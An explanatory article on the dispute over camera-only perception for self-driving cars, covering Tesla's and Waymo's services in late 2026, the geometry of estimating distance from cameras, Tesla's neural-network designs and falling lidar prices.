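# Self-Driving Without Lidar: The Dispute over Camera-Only Perception and Tesla's Missed Deadlines

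## What is the dispute, and what do the cars do today?

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to do the work of a human driver. The public has been able to hail one with nobody at the wheel since 2020, when Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, opened such a service near Phoenix, Arizona. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing the return of its own laser pulses. Most other operators of driverless taxis, including Amazon's subsidiary Zoox and the Chinese company Baidu, use similar sensors. Tesla, the electric-car maker run by Elon Musk, is instead trying to build a car that drives itself using only cameras and neural networks, which are programs trained on examples rather than programmed with hand-written rules.

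Tesla's approach is to detect and locate everything around the car from camera images, without lidar or radar. Engineers call this camera-only (or vision-only) perception. The dispute is over whether it can ever be good enough for the car to drive without a human driver.

### The driving task and the sensors

Textbooks divide driving into perceiving, predicting and planning. Perceiving means working out what is around the car, where each thing is and how fast it is moving. For example, the car might detect a cyclist 20 metres ahead and a parked van just beyond. Predicting means estimating what each thing will do over the next few seconds, such as that the cyclist will probably swing out to pass the van. Planning means choosing a path and speed that allow for that. The car then steers, brakes or accelerates.

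Older designs use a separate program for each job, and each program passes its result to the next. Tesla now favours an end-to-end network, a single neural network trained to turn sensor data directly into driving actions. It still has to do all three jobs, but nobody can identify where inside it perceiving stops and planning starts. The dispute over lidar is mostly about perceiving, where mistakes affect every later step, since the planner cannot brake for a pedestrian whom the perception stage missed.

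A camera takes many images a second, each recording the brightness and colour of the light from each point in the scene. Because it captures colour and fine detail, it is well suited to reading traffic lights, lane paint and the lettering on signs. It does not record distance, so software has to estimate that from the images.

A radar sends out radio waves and records their echoes. An echo's delay gives the distance to the object that reflected it, and the shift in the echo's frequency gives the speed at which the object is approaching or receding. The picture is coarse, so a radar can detect a large object 80 metres ahead and closing fast while giving little idea of its outline.

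A lidar does the same timing with laser light. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a pulse that returns after 200 billionths of a second has travelled 60 metres, and the surface that reflected it is 30 metres away. The lidar repeats this measurement many times a second in different directions to build a three-dimensional cloud of points around the car, which records shape and position but not colour.

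### Driving with a supervisor and driving without one

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed together, but a human must constantly watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 3, the human may look away but must respond when the system requests it. At Level 4, the system does all of the driving within set limits and must bring the car to a safe stop itself if something goes wrong. Level 5 would have no limits. The scale grades responsibility, not skill, so a Level 2 car may handle far more roads than a Level 4 taxi that never leaves one city.

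The "set limits" of Level 4 are called the operational design domain, meaning the places, hours, speeds and weather in which a system's designers intend it to drive. The area covered can vary widely between cities. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduced Bloomberg estimates that put Waymo's service area at more than 860 square kilometres around San Francisco but only 130 in Dallas. Some boundaries have little to do with how hard the roads are to drive. *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla drew its new Houston area in the shape of a rocket in October 2026.

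An operational design domain can also shrink. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's recall papers list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or injury. Waymo had no software remedy yet, so it temporarily removed freeways from the domain. The cars entered the closed lanes even though they had lidar and radar as well as cameras.

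In most of those incidents, a driver at the wheel would have corrected the car's mistake. Good supervised driving is therefore weak evidence that a car can drive alone, as some invented figures illustrate. If a car makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, an owner who drives 12,000 miles a year will correct it about once a year and will sincerely tell friends that the car drives itself. If the same software runs 1,000 taxis that each cover 150 miles a day with nobody inside to correct it, the fleet will make 15 dangerous mistakes a day. Reducing that to one a month would require software about 450 times more reliable, and the owner would need centuries of driving to confirm the improvement.

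### The two positions

Tesla argues that camera images must contain enough information to drive by, because people manage with two eyes and built roads, signs and signals for drivers who rely on sight. It holds that computers can learn to use that information by training on huge amounts of driving video, which its customers' cars can supply. Cameras are cheap, and every new Tesla already has them. If the software learns to drive in general, expanding to another city should take little more than switching it on there.

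Paxton (2026), a robotics blogger, argued in *Cybercab Scale-up* that Tesla is betting on end-to-end learning to reach more cities than Waymo, and to reach them sooner. He saw some evidence for this in Tesla's driver assistance, which already works in many countries, and in Wayve, a company with a similar strategy that once drove through 90 cities in 90 days. Both examples had a human ready to take over, so they suggest that learned driving works in many places but don't show whether it is reliable enough without one.

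Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov gave the opposing view at Startup School, an event run by the start-up investor Y Combinator. TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can't support fully autonomous driving systems* reported the talk in August 2026. Dolgov did not mention Tesla by name, and he accepted its premise that humans "can drive with just eyes." He argued that cameras alone might "approximately match" a human driver, but that a fully autonomous service needs more than that. He also said that using several kinds of sensor does more than provide a backup when one fails.

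The strongest argument for adding sensors such as lidar is that a company with no driver to fall back on is responsible for every mistake its cars make over millions of miles, so the cars need to be much safer than human drivers. On this view, sensors that measure distance directly and have different weaknesses from cameras would achieve that faster and more reliably than waiting for image software to become good enough.

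Neither side disputes that people can drive by sight. They disagree about whether a neural network can get from camera images what a person gets from sight, whether matching a person would be enough, and how long developing it would take compared with buying the extra sensors.

### The services in December 2026

Tesla offers two products that are easy to confuse. One is FSD (Supervised), short for "Full Self-Driving", which is software for customers' cars. It steers, brakes, changes lanes and handles junctions, but the driver must watch it at all times, which makes it Level 2. *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December, reports that Tesla has renamed the software "Tesla Assisted Driving" in China and that FSD has 1.7 million paying users worldwide. None of them had unsupervised driving, in which no human in the car is responsible for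 watching the road.

The second product, Robotaxi, is Tesla's ride service, which uses Model Y cars and the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. It covers eight cities in Texas and Florida. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, put the fleet at more than 1,300 cars, a figure from a website that relies partly on sightings by the public. Cybercabs were carrying riders in Austin and Dallas and were due to start in Miami on 10 December.

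Tesla withdrew its safety staff from the Model Ys gradually. In August, Bonk (2026) reported only that the Austin fleet seemed to be driving by itself (*Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised*). In Dallas, the Model Ys have run round the clock with no safety employee in the driver's seat since 11 November, according to *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Musk told shareholders that Tesla staff still move stuck cars remotely (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026).

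Waymo's service is older and larger. In July it had 11 service areas, according to Quartz (2026): Austin, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Miami, Orlando, Phoenix, Nashville and Atlanta. Waymo added Denver, San Diego and Tampa around the start of September, bringing the total to 14 according to Electrek's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities*. In *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, Herger (2026) counted 15 metropolitan areas in October.

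Waymo opens each new city in stages. A specialist first sits behind the wheel, then the cars drive empty or with only employees aboard, as Waymo described in July for its four newest cities. The company then admits people from a waiting list, and finally opens the app to anyone. San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa reached this last stage on 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

Tesla's customer cars typically carry eight outward-facing cameras. Waymo's fifth-generation system, on its Jaguar cars, has 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars. Its sixth-generation system, introduced on a purpose-built van now called the Ojai, has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars.

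| | FSD (Supervised) | Tesla Robotaxi | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras only | Cameras only | Cameras, lidar and radar |
| Who watches the road | The human driver, at all times | The software in Cybercabs and in Dallas Model Ys; Tesla has also run Model Ys with an employee aboard | The software |
| Where | Any road the driver chooses, in countries where Tesla has released it | Parts of eight cities in Texas and Florida | Parts of 15 US metropolitan areas; no freeways since November |
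| Hours | Any | Round the clock in Dallas | Round the clock |
| Scale | 1.7 million paying users | More than 1,300 cars | About 4,000 to 4,500 cars |

The available counts of the fleets measure different things. Texas keeps a public register of driverless vehicles, and on 19 November IT之家 reported that it held 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymos. A registered car may not yet carry passengers. Hale (2026) reports in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* that the register held 1,107 Cybercabs by 29 November, but riders had logged only 518 of them on the road. Hale adds that Texas lets Tesla keep its own list. The Cybercabs and the 734 Model Ys on the register ten days earlier add up to about 1,840 Teslas registered in Texas alone, some 500 more than the public tracker found in all cities combined. Sightings miss cars in service that nobody has reported, so Tesla's working fleet probably lies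 between the two totals.

Waymo's numbers have the same gap. Around the start of September, Bloomberg estimated that it had more than 300 cars in Austin, about 100 in Dallas, more than 50 in Houston and dozens in San Antonio. That is roughly 500 in Texas, compared with 1,321 on the register in November. Growth over the autumn may explain part of the difference. Waymo does not publish exact counts by city. Its recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, though the number carrying passengers on a given day may differ. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported about 4,000 vehicles in October and a target of 20,000 by the end of 2027.

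Tesla and Waymo both sell rides in Houston, where their fleets are small. Lambert put Tesla's at 34 cars in late October, a few weeks after Bloomberg estimated Waymo's at a little over 50.

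## How does a car judge distance with cameras alone?

Each pixel in a camera image records light that arrived along a straight line, but not how far away the light started. A car 1.5 metres tall and 50 metres away therefore appears the same size as a scale model 15 centimetres tall and 5 metres away. To estimate distance, a task engineers call depth estimation, software needs information that a single image lacks. It can assume the size of the object or the shape of the road, compare views from different places, or apply patterns learned from earlier scenes.

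### Known sizes and a flat road

The size of an image depends on the lens, which engineers describe by its focal length, f. Measured in pixels, f is the number of pixels that an object would span if it were as tall as it is far away. An object of height H at distance Z spans h = fH/Z pixels, so its distance is

Z = fH / h

If a camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a car 1.5 metres tall is 60 pixels tall in the image, the car is 2,000 × 1.5 / 60 = 50 metres away. Software can count the pixels, but it has to assume the car's real height from the kind of object it has recognised. Distance is proportional to that height, so any percentage error in the height causes the same percentage error in the distance. If the software assumes a height of 1.575 metres, which is 5% too tall, it calculates a distance of 52.5 metres, which is 5% too far.

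A 5% error is reasonable for cars, although many SUVs are 15% taller than a saloon. People's heights vary more. If the software mistakes a 1.2-metre child for a 1.7-metre adult, it places a child who is 30 metres away at 42.5 metres, and the car brakes later than it should.

The road gives another cue, which works even if the software can't tell what the object is. If a camera is at height C above a flat road, and an object touches the road y pixels below the horizon in the image, the object's distance is fC/y. For a camera 1.4 metres up, a tyre 50 metres away touches the road 56 pixels below the horizon. The method fails on hills and is very sensitive to the tilt of the camera. Braking or a heavy load in the boot can easily tilt a car by a tenth of a degree, which shifts the image by about 3.5 pixels. If the software doesn't correct for the tilt, it can put that tyre more than 3 metres too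 far away.

### Two views of the same thing

Software can estimate distance without assuming an object's size by comparing two images taken from different positions. Suppose two cameras point the same way and sit a distance B apart, called the baseline. An object appears in slightly different places in the two images. This difference, called the disparity, is d = fB/Z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels and Z is the distance to the object, so Z = fB/d. The disparity shrinks as the distance grows.

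Matching the two images is never exact, and the effect of a matching error follows from the formula. Differentiating Z = fB/d shows that a small error in d changes Z by fB/d² times that error. Substituting d = fB/Z gives

distance error = Z² × (disparity error) / (f × B)

With a focal length (f) of 2,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart (B), f × B is 600. If the software matches the images to within a quarter of a pixel, the error at 50 metres is 2,500 × 0.25 / 600, or about 1 metre. At 100 metres it is 10,000 × 0.25 / 600, or about 4 metres, because the error grows with the square of the distance. A wider baseline, more pixels or a longer lens would reduce the error, though a longer lens would also narrow the view.

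The table compares the three methods for this invented camera.

| True distance | Height assumed 5% wrong | Two cameras, quarter-pixel error | Road contact, camera tilt wrong by 0.1° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 1.3 m | 0.3 m | 0.8 m |
| 50 m | 2.5 m | 1.0 m | 3.3 m |
| 100 m | 5.0 m | 4.2 m | 14 m |
| 150 m | 7.5 m | 9.4 m | 35 m |

Comparing two views is by far the most accurate method at close range. Beyond about 120 metres, working from a good assumption about an object's size is more accurate, because the error grows only in proportion to the distance. People judge distance in roughly the same way. Human eyes are only about 6.5 centimetres apart, so comparing their images helps little with a car far down the road, and drivers rely mostly on its apparent size and its position on the road.

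A single moving camera can also supply two views, one before and one after it moves. This is called motion parallax. The same error formula applies, but the baseline is only the movement across the line of sight, and a car mostly moves along it. Take a pedestrian standing 50 metres ahead and 3 metres to one side. When the car drives 5 metres forward, it moves only about 0.3 metres across the line of sight, so the two views give no better a distance estimate than two cameras 0.3 metres apart. For a point exactly on the car's path, the baseline is zero, and the software has to rely on how fast the object's edges spread outwards in the image.

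Motion parallax also assumes that the object is standing still. A lorry travelling ahead at the car's own speed keeps the same size and position in every image, whether it is 30 metres away or 80. To judge its distance, the software needs a second camera, the lorry's position on the road or an assumption about its size.

### What a trained network adds

Engineers once wrote separate rules for each of these cues, but a neural network can learn to combine them. To train one, engineers collect images of scenes in which an instrument has measured the distance to many points. The network estimates a distance for each pixel, and a training program compares the estimates with the measurements and adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the difference slightly. After many repetitions, the parameters reflect regularities such as the usual height of a van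 and the way lanes narrow and road texture becomes finer with distance.

A network can combine many cues instead of relying on one assumed height. In an image of a hatchback, these include its wheels, its number plate, the place where its tyres meet the road and the width of the lane beside it. The network can also estimate the distance to a blank wall, where software that compares two views finds no detail to match.

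Learned cues depend on the training examples, however. According to *Tesla AI Day 2021*, a set of technical talks by Tesla staff (Karpathy, Elluswamy and colleagues, 2021), engineers making artificial driving scenes for training could not use just four or five car models, because the network would learn the sizes of those cars and misjudge others. They instead built a library of thousands of objects, including a moose. Real video can leave similar gaps, which are harder to spot. A network trained on few examples of a trailer carrying a boat, or a lorry lying on its side, still estimates a distance for it. It bases the estimate on familiar things the object resembles, and may give no warning that the estimate is unreliable.

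### From separate images to one overhead view

Tesla's first driver-assistance cars, in 2014, had one forward camera, a radar and 12 ultrasonic sensors, and used perception software from the Israeli supplier Mobileye. Tesla's planning software received the results from Mobileye's chip, but Tesla could not inspect or change how the chip produced them. Kerry 刘向科, a former manager of AI hardware at Tesla, told the Chinese outlet 硅谷101 that the company had no alternative at the time. After the two companies split in 2016, Tesla fitted eight cameras and an Nvidia chip, and within six months it had replaced Mobileye's perception software with its own. It switched to its own chip design in 2019.

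Tesla's early software analysed each image separately. Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's vision team, described its structure in *Tesla AI Day 2021*. The first part of the network, called the backbone, turns an image of 1,280 by 960 pixels into grids of numbers, called features, that record which patterns appear where. Some grids hold fine detail and others summarise the whole scene, and the network combines them. For example, a few ambiguous pixels are more likely to be a car if they lie where a motorway disappears into the distance. Smaller networks called heads then use the shared features for separate tasks, such as detecting cars, traffic lights or lane lines. Tesla called this design a HydraNet, after the many-headed monster.

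This was enough for following a lane on a motorway, but not for Smart Summon, a feature that drives an empty car through a car park to its owner. The network drew kerbs accurately on each image, but when Tesla's engineers projected the lines onto a map of the ground, the result was too distorted to drive on. Karpathy said this was because the projection needs an extremely accurate distance for every pixel. By the road formula, for the camera in the examples above, drawing a kerb one pixel too high moves it almost 1 metre at a distance of 50 metres and almost 4 metres at 100. Large vehicles were also a problem, because one could stretch across five of the eight cameras with no camera showing all of it.

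Tesla's solution was to feed all the images into one network that produces its results directly on an overhead view, a map of the ground around the car. It works in these steps:

1. Cameras sit at slightly different angles on every car, so the network first warps each image into what a standard camera would have recorded.
2. The backbone extracts features from each image.
3. The network lays an empty grid over the ground around the car. For each cell it computes a query, a list of numbers that encodes the cell's position and the kind of information needed there.
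4. Each patch of each image gets a key, which encodes what the patch contains and where it lies, and a value, which holds its features.
5. The network compares each cell's query with every key, then fills the cell with a weighted mixture of the values that match best.

Software could calculate directly which pixels correspond to a given patch of flat ground, but the road may slope, or a van may hide the kerb. The weights in step 5 depend on the images, so the network can draw evidence from other pixels when the obvious ones don't help. Karpathy called the improvement "night and day" and showed clips in which the new network placed kerbs and large vehicles far more steadily than the old one.

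### Memory and speed

An overhead view from one instant still can't show whether a car is parked or moving. Software can calculate speed by estimating the distance twice and dividing the change by the time between, but this magnifies errors. If two estimates at 100 metres, made half a second apart, have independent errors of typically 4 metres each, the speed will typically be off by roughly 11 metres per second, or 40 kilometres per hour. Errors that stay the same from one image to the next affect the speed much less. If the software assumes that a car is 5% taller than it is, every distance is 5% too long, so the speed is only 5% wrong.

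Tesla gave the network a memory that holds features from recent images and a record of how the car has moved. The memory stores features about every 27 milliseconds, which helps the network keep track of a car that passes behind another. It also stores them each time the car has travelled a set distance, so that a long wait at a red light doesn't erase the features of turn arrows painted further back. One version of the memory is a grid representing the ground, which the network updates only where the cameras have a clear view.

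Tesla used this network to justify dropping radar in 2021. In a talk, Karpathy plotted its distances and speeds for a vehicle against the radar's. The single-image network estimated speed poorly, while the video network's speeds matched the radar's almost exactly. This supports the claim that cameras can measure speed well, but Tesla chose the clip, and the talk gave no average error over many drives or breakdown by distance. The comparison was also only with radar, which has errors of its own.

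### Occupancy networks

A car must also avoid things that its software cannot identify. Ashok Elluswamy, now head of Tesla's AI team, explained the company's approach in *[CVPR'22 WAD] Keynote* (Elluswamy, 2022), a talk at a computer-vision conference. He began with two methods that Tesla had found inadequate. One labelled each pixel as drivable or not, which gave a few pixels near the horizon a huge influence on the map. The other estimated a distance for every pixel. The resulting images looked impressive, but when engineers plotted the points in three dimensions, distant walls came out wavy. At the edge of a vehicle, the estimates also changed gradually from the vehicle's distance to the background's, which put false points in the empty space between them.

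An occupancy network divides the space around the car into small blocks, called voxels, and estimates the probability that each one is occupied. It takes in all eight video streams and uses queries as the overhead view does, but each query stands for a position in three dimensions. By combining features over time, the network also estimates how the contents of each voxel are moving, which is called occupancy flow. Without flow, the car would treat the vehicle ahead as a wall and brake for it. In 2022 the network took about 10 milliseconds to run on the car's computer.

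Elluswamy's best example of why this helps is a pickup truck that looked like a fence. At the time, Tesla had one network for moving objects and planned to use the new occupancy network only for fixed ones. While the truck was moving, the software classified it as a truck. After it had stood at a traffic light for several minutes, the moving-object network stopped reporting it, and an occupancy network limited to fixed objects would have left it out too. So Tesla made the occupancy network cover everything. The planner then needs to know only that something fills a space and how it is moving. A year later, though, in *[CVPR'23 WAD] Keynote* (Elluswamy, 2023), he pointed out that smoke and flying paper also occupy space but a car can drive through them, so a driving system also has to work out what a thing is made of.

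Occupancy networks improve how the software represents distance, but they can't add distance information that the images lack. If a quarter-pixel error makes an object's position uncertain by 4 metres, a well-trained network will spread its probability over several metres of voxels instead of placing the surface at one wrong distance. This spread is more useful to a planner, and longer video can narrow it, but the car is still less certain about distant objects than about near ones.

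### Where the training distances come from

Training a network this way requires the true positions of things, which come from two main sources. The more direct one is lidar. A company fits a few test cars with lidar and the same cameras as its production cars, and records from both at once. Software then matches each laser point to a pixel, giving that pixel a measured distance, typically accurate to a few centimetres. For an occupancy network, lidar also shows which space is empty, because each laser pulse must have crossed empty space before it reached the surface that reflected it. The software can therefore mark the voxels on the pulse's path as empty and the one at the end as filled. Production cars can then use the trained network without lidar.

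Engineers can also use lidar to test a camera network. They keep some recordings out of the training set, run the network on them and compare its distances with the lidar's, sorted by range, weather and type of object. This would show, for instance, whether a network that is accurate for cars is poor at judging the distance to debris on the road. But a few dozen test cars encounter far fewer rare situations than millions of customers' cars, so a network can still fail on a scene that no lidar car recorded.

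Tesla has bought lidars, though it sells no car with one. The manufacturer Luminar named Tesla as its largest lidar customer in the first quarter of 2024, and the units presumably went to test cars. In its public talks, Tesla has emphasised the other source, its customers' own video. Servers can process a clip after it is recorded, using later images to work out distances in earlier ones. Something 100 metres away in one image may be only 10 metres away a few seconds later, when its distance is easy to measure. With the two cameras from the earlier example, the error at 10 metres is only about 4 centimetres. Adding the distance the car drove in between gives the object's distance in the first image.

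The method's accuracy depends on how well the car records its own movement. A Tesla engineer put the drift in that record at about 1.3 centimetres per metre, according to a transcript that L0rdCha0s published as *Tesla AI Day 2022 Transcription with Whisper*. Over 90 metres, the drift would come to about 1.2 metres, compared with an error of 4 metres for a direct estimate. Tesla reduces the drift by aligning recordings from many cars that passed the same place. Distances to moving objects are harder to judge because the software has to separate their movement from the car's.

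To remove radar, Tesla used hindsight labelling to produce more than 10 billion labels from 2.5 million clips, and it collected data on 200 specific conditions. It added one of these conditions after the early network lost track of the vehicle ahead when snow from a truck obscured the view. Tesla collected similar clips from its fleet, labelled 10,000 of them within a week and retrained the network, which then kept the vehicle in its memory. The 2022 occupancy network used 1.4 billion video frames, with no human labelling.

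If an object is hard to see in every image of a clip, labels made from those images may contain the same error as the network trained on them, so comparing the two will not reveal it. An independent sensor, such as lidar, would. In 2021 Tesla had such a sensor in the radar on its older cars.

### The end-to-end network

Until about 2023, Tesla's perception networks passed their results to a separate planner, which searched through thousands of possible manoeuvres, scored each for safety, comfort and progress, and smoothed the best one. By 2022 the perception networks had grown to about a billion parameters in total. One of them described lanes point by point, much as a language model writes a sentence. Engineers adopted this method because, when it was unclear whether a road had two lanes or three, simpler networks drew something in between.

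Tesla then merged perception and planning into one end-to-end network. The change cut the code from about 300,000 lines to 2,000, according to 硅谷101. Elluswamy gave two reasons for the merger in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). Rules are very hard to write for choices such as whether to drive through a deep puddle or around it on the wrong side of an empty road. The hand-over from perception to planning also loses information, notably how uncertain each measurement is. If a planner receives only the figure "60 metres", it cannot allow for the possibility that the true distance is 50. A single network can in principle take that uncertainty into account when braking.

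Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that the VP repeated his argument for end-to-end AI in an article on X, contrasting the approach with that of rivals that keep perception, planning and control separate.

The drawback is that learning becomes much harder. Elluswamy estimated that 30 seconds of history from seven 5-megapixel cameras comes to roughly two billion tokens, or small pieces of input. The network must turn these into about two numbers, the next steering angle and the next acceleration. With so much input, a training program can easily find false patterns, such as a link between braking and the movement of tree branches. Tesla addresses this with data from its fleet, which drives the equivalent of 500 years every day. Software in the cars picks out the rare moments worth keeping.

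This network can learn to brake at the right moment without ever producing a distance, such as "43 metres", in a form that anyone could read. Tesla also trains it to produce three-dimensional outputs, including occupancy, the positions of vehicles and a model of the scene made of coloured blobs, a technique called Gaussian splatting. Elluswamy noted that ordinary splatting works badly on driving video because a car going straight ahead provides little baseline, the weakness of motion parallax described above. Tesla's version uses a trained network to fill in the geometry that the views do not determine. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (February 2026), Elluswamy said that engineers can attach such outputs during training and detach them in the car, which then sends a control command 36 times a second.

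These outputs help engineers find mistakes. If a car parks too close to another, they can check whether the network had the geometry wrong. The outputs are weaker as proof of safety, because a correct three-dimensional picture shows that the information was in the network, not that the steering and braking depended on it. The car's two computers also compare results, as Elluswamy explained in a talk of the same title in June 2026. This guards against a failed chip but is much less likely to catch a misjudged distance, because both computers run a copy of the network on the same kind of images.

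### Version 15 and what Tesla keeps to itself

Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to customers in November 2026. Its network has about 10 billion parameters, up from about 1 billion, and links prediction and control more closely, according to IT之家's *马斯克称特斯拉FSD v15实景视图仅动用AI4芯片一个TRIP加速器一半算力* (2026). The same software drives the Robotaxi fleet. Tesla trained its new vision encoder, the part that interprets images, on millions of internet videos, according to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*.

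Internet video probably helps with unusual objects, since it contains many more of them than any fleet will encounter. It is less likely to improve distance measurement, because the formula Z = fH/h requires the camera's focal length, which is rarely known for internet video. The network must still learn scale mainly from cameras whose properties Tesla knows.

Version 15 also shows the driver a video of the car's surroundings, called Reality View. According to *Musk erklärt, wie Teslas Reality View entsteht* (Seyfferth, 2026), a model with a billion parameters generates the video. Such a model can draw a convincing street even from poor input, so a sharp picture is not evidence that the car has judged distances correctly.

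Tesla has published a good deal about its designs up to 2022 and much less since. Elluswamy described the input figures in his June talk as an illustration and "not the exact configuration". Tesla has not said how its current network is built, how much of the training data carries measured distances, or whether lidar supplied any of them. It has also not published its cameras' distance errors at different ranges, which would best show how far the software has overcome the geometry. For version 15, Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in how often a driver must step in to prevent something serious, and credits the new encoder. But it has not released the rate before or after (Faisal, 2026, *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*). Even if it had, those rates would count every kind of mistake, not only errors in judging distance.

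## Why leave lidar and radar out?

Lidar would measure the distances that Tesla's network has to estimate, but Musk rejected it. At an event for investors in April 2019, he called lidar "a fool's errand" and said that anyone relying on it was "doomed", New Atlas reported. He and his engineers have defended the choice by citing the example of human drivers, cost, training data and simplicity.

### People drive with their eyes

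Musk repeated the first argument in July 2026, in a reply on X to news that Volvo was giving up lidar. He wrote that humans drive with neural networks and optical sensors, and that self-driving cars do too (IT之家).

Human drivers show that an eye and a brain can do the job, but a camera and a car's computer are different equipment. A person with normal sight can separate details a sixtieth of a degree apart, so an image needs about 60 pixels per degree to match. The camera in the earlier examples, with its focal length of 2,000 pixels, has about 35, so it would have to be much closer than a person to read the same sign. But the eye is that sharp only in about the central two degrees of its view, and a driver has to turn round to look behind, while eight cameras record every direction at once.

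Dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest and darkest things a sensor can record in one view, matters when a car leaves a tunnel or faces a low sun. Manufacturers of automotive image sensors quote about a million to one, which they reach by combining long and short exposures. In the human eye, each part of the retina adjusts its own sensitivity, and the gaze moves between shadow and sky. Drivers also squint, lower the visor or shift their heads until the mirror blocks the sun, which a camera fixed to the car can't do. The quoted range of cameras isn't clearly worse than the eye's, but drivers have more ways to recover when they can't see.

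The brain is the harder part to replace. A driver who sees a ball roll out between parked cars expects a child to follow, and learned to expect this long before learning to drive. Tesla is betting that a network can learn enough of this from video. Every self-driving company faces the same difficulty, though. Lidar helps software measure the scene but helps very little with understanding it, because a point cloud reveals less than an image does about what a child is going to do.

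Dolgov objected that matching a human is not enough for a service without drivers. Tesla can reasonably answer that many human crashes happen because the driver was drunk, tired, speeding or looking at a phone, so a car that never does these things could be safer than the average person without seeing any better. But sober, attentive people also crash at night or in glare, and a car with human sight would probably still have some of those crashes.

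Regulators are beginning to set their own safety targets for self-driving cars. *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026) reports that China's first compulsory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars requires them to be at least as safe as a qualified, attentive human driver. A plan that nine Chinese agencies issued in September aims for self-driving cars to be substantially safer than human drivers, according to the reference list *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), so driving as well as a good human would not be enough to meet that goal.

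### What a lidar costs

In 2019 Musk described lidars as "expensive sensors that are unnecessary", comparing them to a collection of human appendices (Jalopnik's *Why Elon Musk Shouldn't Dismiss Lidar*). He did not object to lidar elsewhere, and his rocket company SpaceX had developed its own to dock its Dragon capsule with the International Space Station. But he said lidar would be worthless in cars once software had solved vision.

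Lidar's price was an obstacle when Tesla chose cameras. A lidar with 64 laser beams cost as much as $75,000 in 2015 and 2016, according to *特斯拉被困纯视觉* (Eastland, 2026), an opinion piece hostile to Tesla's approach. The consultancy Sigmaintell similarly says lidar prices fell from $80,000 to $200, according to 金融界's *群智咨询：激光雷达从8万美元跌至200美元 中国厂商垄断全球95%市场* (2026).

Company accounts support the lower figure. 刘 gives average prices for two Chinese manufacturers, Hesai and Seyond, up to early 2026, and 中国汽车报's *出货飙升之后，激光雷达行业步入大考之年* (2026) gives Hesai's for the second quarter. For the third quarter, 刘's *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成* (2026) reports that Hesai earned 978 million yuan in revenue from about 729,700 lidar units, or 1,340 yuan each. The table converts yuan at 6.7 to the dollar, the rate in Hesai's accounts for that quarter.

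| Period | Lidar | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 64-beam unit | Up to $75,000 |
| 2024 | Seyond, for driver assistance | $662 |
| 2024 | Hesai, for driver assistance | 3,900 yuan ($580) |
| 2025 | Seyond, for driver assistance | $443 |
| 2025 | Hesai, for driver assistance | 1,800 yuan ($270) |
| January–March 2026 | Hesai, all units | 1,441 yuan ($215) |
| April–June 2026 | Hesai | 1,297 yuan ($195) |
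| July–September 2026 | Hesai, all units | 1,340 yuan ($200) |

Hesai's lidar division made an operating profit of 145 million yuan in the third quarter, so it isn't selling at a loss to win customers. Eastland names two small cars that now come with lidar, the BYD Seagull at about 90,000 yuan and the Leapmotor A10 at about 80,000 yuan. A $200 sensor is less than 2% of either car's price.

The comparison with 2015 somewhat overstates the fall in lidar prices. The expensive early units spun to scan a full circle, and Sigmaintell says such designs are now used mainly on robotaxis and test cars. The cheap ones usually cover only one direction. A driverless car needs several lidars, along with wiring, cleaning, calibration and computing. Even so, a taxi that covers 150 miles a day for five years drives about 270,000 miles, so a $10,000 set of sensors would add less than four cents a mile. If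 Tesla put one $200 lidar in each of the roughly 1.6 million cars it sells in a year, it would spend about $320 million.

Musk also worried about power use. In 2019 he said that a self-driving system drawing a kilowatt would cut a Model 3's range by a quarter at 12 miles per hour. That is a good argument for efficient computers, but a modern automotive lidar typically draws only 10 to 20 watts, less than 1% of the roughly 3 kilowatts the car uses at that speed.

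The claim that lidar is too expensive for ordinary cars was reasonable in 2016 but is now wrong, at least in China. Carmakers elsewhere may not get Chinese prices. Sigmaintell estimates that Chinese companies hold 95% of the world lidar market, and in 2024 the US Defense Department put Hesai on its list of Chinese military companies. Cheap units can also have defects. 中国汽车报 describes a recall over a supplier's manufacturing fault that could damage a power chip inside the lidar, causing driver assistance to switch off or fail to start.

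Musk's other claim, that lidar is unnecessary because cameras can do the whole job, doesn't depend on lidar's price. If he is right, even a $200 sensor is a waste of money, but otherwise lidar might be worth buying at $10,000.

### Learning from customers' cars

Rare situations are common when taken together, and a company can't list them all in advance. Musk said in 2019 that Tesla had a good simulator but that it missed "the long tail of weird things that happen in the real world" (Zeus News). His solution was to use customers' cars to find them.

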